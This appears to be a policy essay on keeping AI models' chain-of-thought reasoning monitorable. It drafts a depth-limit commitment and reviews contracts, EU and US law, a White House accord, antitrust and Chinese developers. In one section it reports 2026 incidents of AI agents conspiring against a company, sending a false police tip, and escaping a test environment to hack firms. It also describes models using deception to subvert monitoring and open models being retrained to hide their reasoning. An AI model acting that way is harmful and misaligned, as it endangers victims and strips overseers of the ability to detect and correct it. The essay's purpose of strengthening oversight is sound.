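> OpenAI will not train, use or release a near-frontier model with an opaque serial depth above 25,000 steps under Redwood Research's counting rule. The count will include the most loops the model can run and anything besides written tokens that carries information from one token to the next. Experiments that together use less than 1% of OpenAI's yearly training compute are exempt. This commitment applies while at least two of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta keep the same limit and pass the same checks. A named outside evaluator will check OpenAI's models every six months,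 and before OpenAI first uses a new near-frontier model. The evaluator will publish only whether each model is within the limit, and any employee may dispute its finding in confidence. OpenAI may raise its limit only if the evaluator finds that another company has a more capable model that exceeds 25,000 steps, or has released a more capable model and refuses to have it checked. OpenAI will give 90 days' public notice, and its new limit will be the rival's confirmed depth, or 37,500 steps if nobody can confirm it. If fewer than two of the named companies still take part, OpenAI will keep its current limit for another 90 days and publish its reasons before leaving.

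The limit would allow modest looping. By the conversion formula given earlier, a model that represents each token with 16,384 numbers and handles about a million tokens of text would add 56 + 20 + 17 = 93 steps per layer. With 120 layers, its depth would be about 11,200 steps, or 22,300 if it ran every layer twice and 33,500 if it ran them three times. The limit would therefore allow two passes but not three. In the research on loops, two passes captured most of the measured gain.

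The developers would need a common starting date, because otherwise each could wait for two others to go first. They would also need the same evaluator, or evaluators that apply the rule in the same way.

If Meta refuses to join and the other three go ahead, the commitment still applies, because it requires only two of OpenAI's three named rivals to join. If it required all three, Meta could block it by staying out.

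If Meta builds a heavily looped model that is weaker than OpenAI's, OpenAI has no right to raise its limit. This restriction prevents OpenAI from using a minor competitor as an excuse, but the public would still bear any risk from Meta's model.

If Meta's model is more capable and Meta won't let anyone check it, OpenAI may loosen its own limit on loops. If the evaluator takes 60 days to reach its finding, the notice period would bring OpenAI's wait to about five months after Meta's release. Even then, OpenAI could go only to 37,500 steps, enough for three passes through the 120-layer model but not four, so legibility would decline without collapsing.

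Meta might also have refused only to protect its secrets, even though its model was an ordinary one well within the limit. The other companies would then loosen their limits for no good reason. Meta could prevent this while revealing little by letting the evaluator publish a yes-or-no answer, so the rule gives an honest company a reason to accept a check.

The rule would not stop a rival that expects an enormous gain from unreadable reasoning, and it might not restrain a member that thinks falling five months behind would be fatal. It would also be weak against a member that secretly exceeds the limit, because the only penalty is that the others stop restraining themselves. Each developer could deposit money that it would forfeit for a breach, but an agreement between competitors to punish one another for using a better design would be more likely to attract an antitrust suit. Customers and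 governments are better placed to impose the penalty.

### Contracts with customers and governments

A customer could make legible reasoning a condition of purchase. For example, a bank's contract might require that a model's reasoning-only monitoring score stay above a certain level, and let the bank end the contract and recover a year's fees if it doesn't. The policy post suggested a similar rule for governments, which could refuse to buy any AI whose chain of thought couldn't be monitored well enough.

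Many customers would struggle to enforce such a clause because they can't see the evidence. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic can return the raw chain of thought, a summary, or only a cryptographic signature, while OpenAI provides only summaries. Google shows the full reasoning in its own console but returns only a signature to customers' software. Even a customer that received the full text couldn't tell whether it reflected the computation behind the answer, so the contract would have to rely on an outside evaluator's tests.

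A contract also usually covers only the model the customer buys, not the seller's internal prototypes. A government making a large purchase could insist on a company-wide promise, but a bank probably couldn't, and neither could bind a developer willing to lose the sale.

### What European and state law requires

The EU regulates the most capable general-purpose models through its AI Act, and developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time they bring a model to market, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). The report covers evaluations and safeguards, and includes five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. OpenAI has signed the full code.

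The code does not require legible reasoning. Its safety chapter, published in 2025, gives transparency into chains of thought as an example of an emerging safeguard. The chapter also calls for an outline of the model's architecture, which could alert the AI Office to recurrent depth. But a developer that described the risks honestly and had other adequate safeguards could probably satisfy the code with a model whose reasoning nobody could read.

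The AI Act has stronger penalties than any voluntary agreement. The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law applies to all developers that put their models on the EU market, including Chinese and other foreign developers, whether or not they sign the code. It is much harder for the EU to regulate a prototype that a company uses only for its own research outside Europe.

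In the United States, California's SB-53 (2025) does not require legible reasoning either, but it could make a developer's promise of it enforceable. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and generally forbids materially false statements about that compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer that put a depth limit in its framework would have a legal duty to observe it, which a statement in a blog post or system card might not create.

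Developers can still rewrite their frameworks, and SB-53 gives them 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. A developer could therefore loosen its depth limit, exceed the old limit the next day, and justify the change a month later. To prevent this, it would have to write a notice period into the framework.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The main federal proposal would take a similar approach nationwide. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as referred to two House committees. The bill would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and place heavier duties on larger developers.

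The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the requirements that matter most for legible reasoning. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. A developer counts as large if it has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days of the law taking effect.

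The largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, these organisations could access unredacted records at any time. They would judge whether a developer's monitoring and other safeguards were adequate, and could lose their licences for approving models that turned out to be inadequately protected. They would therefore have good reason to object if a model's reasoning became unreadable and the developer had nothing to replace it.

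The summary contains no rule on chains of thought, and the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths, injuries, property damage and similar harms. An unreadable design would therefore not be a violation by itself. The Commerce Department could suspend a model only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. To cover legible reasoning directly, the department could use its minimum requirements to make each developer state a limit on opaque serial depth and a minimum monitoring score.

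The proposed penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day is large enough to matter. A breach that lasted a year could cost a developer $365 million, while the savings researchers have measured from looping would be worth $68 million to $180 million on a billion-dollar training run. If the developer thought it had only a one-in-four chance of facing the full penalty, its expected cost would be about $91 million, which is more than the smaller saving but less than the larger one. A tenfold gain in efficiency would be worth much more than even the full penalty.

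The bill's threshold could become a loophole too. If an unreadable design were ten times as efficient, a developer might use 10²⁶ operations to match an ordinary model that needed 10²⁷, and avoid the law. The bill would let the department raise the threshold but not lower it.

Employees who reported a breach would also be poorly protected because the bill creates a confidential channel for reporting incidents but doesn't protect them from being fired, as *Congress moves at tech pace* notes. OpenAI nevertheless supports independent audits of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

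The original bill would also have barred states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting obligations on developers. Its sponsors' summary named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published a revised outline, but not the full text, under which more protective state laws would remain in force. If that change is kept, a state could require developers to disclose monitorability results without waiting for Congress.

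*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah state lawmaker Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would protect employees who disclose problems. The federal FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. It is unclear what they would do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

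### The White House Accord

The leading American developers have already accepted some common obligations. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. Each promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of its board.

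The accord's monitoring commitment comes closest to covering legible reasoning. Each company agreed to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). None of the four commitments requires a readable chain of thought. The auditor assesses whether the controls work "as intended", so a company could replace chain-of-thought monitoring with another method and ask the auditor to assess that instead.

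The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Accord also doesn't provide for a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so two companies could pass their audits under quite different standards.

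Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported in December that the companies have since agreed to deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees review compliance by then.

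Those minimum standards are the best immediate chance to get several developers to make the same promise. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they could add a depth limit or a common monitoring test. A federal task force is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about that time, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). But the Accord doesn't require the companies or the task force to address legible reasoning.

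### The legal case against unmonitorable AI

In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that developers must not make their models more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise them. Their argument starts from incidents in 2026, when OpenAI's agents carried out what O'Keefe and Winter call a conspiracy against Hugging Face, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini hacked several companies after breaking out of a test environment.

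Courts often need to know what someone intended as well as what they did, as in a conspiracy case. The same false tip to the police could be a lie or an honest mistake. An AI agent cannot stand trial, but its reasoning can help a court decide whether harm it caused was an accident, whether it had shown similar intentions before, and whether its developer should have noticed. If the agent reasoned in internal numbers, the victim might have no way to prove any of this.

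The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report a model that used deception to subvert its monitoring outside a test, if this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception is much easier to establish when the model has written down its plan. A developer whose model's reasoning was unreadable might report fewer incidents simply because it could not recognise them, and would then look safer than a competitor with a legible model.

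Lawmakers could remove this advantage by shifting the burden of proof to developers that choose unreadable designs. If such a developer's model caused serious harm, a court would presume that the developer should have foreseen the danger unless it proved otherwise. Readable reasoning would then reduce a developer's legal risk. But the law should not reward a developer merely for producing readable text, because a chain of thought can be misleading.

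Legislators could also make developers pay for certain harms regardless of anyone's intentions. Victims could then win compensation without evidence from the model's reasoning, which weakens the argument that accountability depends on legibility. But investigators would still need to find out why the harm happened to prevent the next one, and compensation would be of little use after a catastrophe.

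### The antitrust problem

Any agreement among leading developers may violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, which prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A shared depth limit could do that if it kept a cheaper or more capable product off the market. Good intentions are not enough to make the limit lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding to protect public safety.

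In September Amodei publicly called for slower AI development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis, who lead rival developers, expressed support, The Straits Times reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one.

Both were partly right. A developer doesn't need a waiver to test its own models, publish the results or set a limit for itself. Legal risk increases when companies discuss the limit with one another, and a commitment that applies only while rivals do the same looks more like an agreement than an unconditional promise does. The draft above could be called an agreement even if each company published its version separately.

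A narrow agreement may not need a formal antitrust exemption. The Justice Department can already review a proposed agreement and say whether it currently intends to challenge it, though its answer would not stop customers from suing.

Developers could make the plan easier to defend by letting an independent body set the limit, opening membership to any company, and having the evaluator keep their technical details confidential. They should not discuss prices, release dates or customers. A statute would avoid most of the problem, because companies don't make an agreement with one another by obeying the same law.

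### Chinese and open-weight developers

American companies and courts have limited influence over developers in China. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a developer includes foreign companies doing business in the United States, but American regulators would find it hard to inspect training in China or collect a fine there. The White House Accord has no Chinese signatories. The EU can restrict what a Chinese company sells in Europe, but not what it builds for use in China.

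These developers may have reason to use less legible designs. Researchers at ByteDance, a Chinese company, helped produce some of the best evidence that loops can save training compute. An American agreement would not stop ByteDance from using many loops in its own leading models, though publishing this research does not show that it will.

An international agreement could reach further. The policy post described one as difficult but possible if the United States and China both came to see chain-of-thought monitoring as essential to safety. *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation* (Galetti, 2026) reports that officials from the two countries met in September, ahead of a planned summit, to discuss a channel for communicating about AI concerns. Such a channel could help a government correct a false rumour about a design before the rumour started a race, but it would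 not limit anyone's models.

A treaty on legible reasoning would also require inspectors to check how models are designed, as well as how much computing power developers use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews verification and enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements, some of which set thresholds for computing power. Records of computing power can show that a developer has carried out a large training run, but not whether the resulting model reasons in text. American developers are reluctant to allow the same design checks at home, and governments would be even more reluctant to let a rival power conduct them.

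Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are easier to check because outsiders can calculate their depth from the published files and test their reasoning without the developer's permission. Under the draft commitment, the evaluator could therefore compare an open Chinese model with the limit even if its developer refused to cooperate. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which may be easier to verify than the secret models of American companies. Outsiders still cannot check the models that these Chinese developers do not release.

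However, nobody can recall an open model after its release. Users can retrain it to hide its reasoning or try to add loops, and there may be too many of them, or they may be too anonymous, for any regulator to find. So far, successfully converting even small models to looped designs has required a lot of further training, which limits how many people could do it well. An agreement could require the original developer to release only legible models, but it could not guarantee that those models would stay legible.

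The leading developers don't have to wait for everyone to join. The draft commitment lets them ignore an outsider with an unreadable model as long as their own models are more capable. If a Chinese developer overtook them with such a model, they could raise their limits after 90 days' notice, but only up to the rival's confirmed depth, or up to 37,500 steps if nobody could confirm it.
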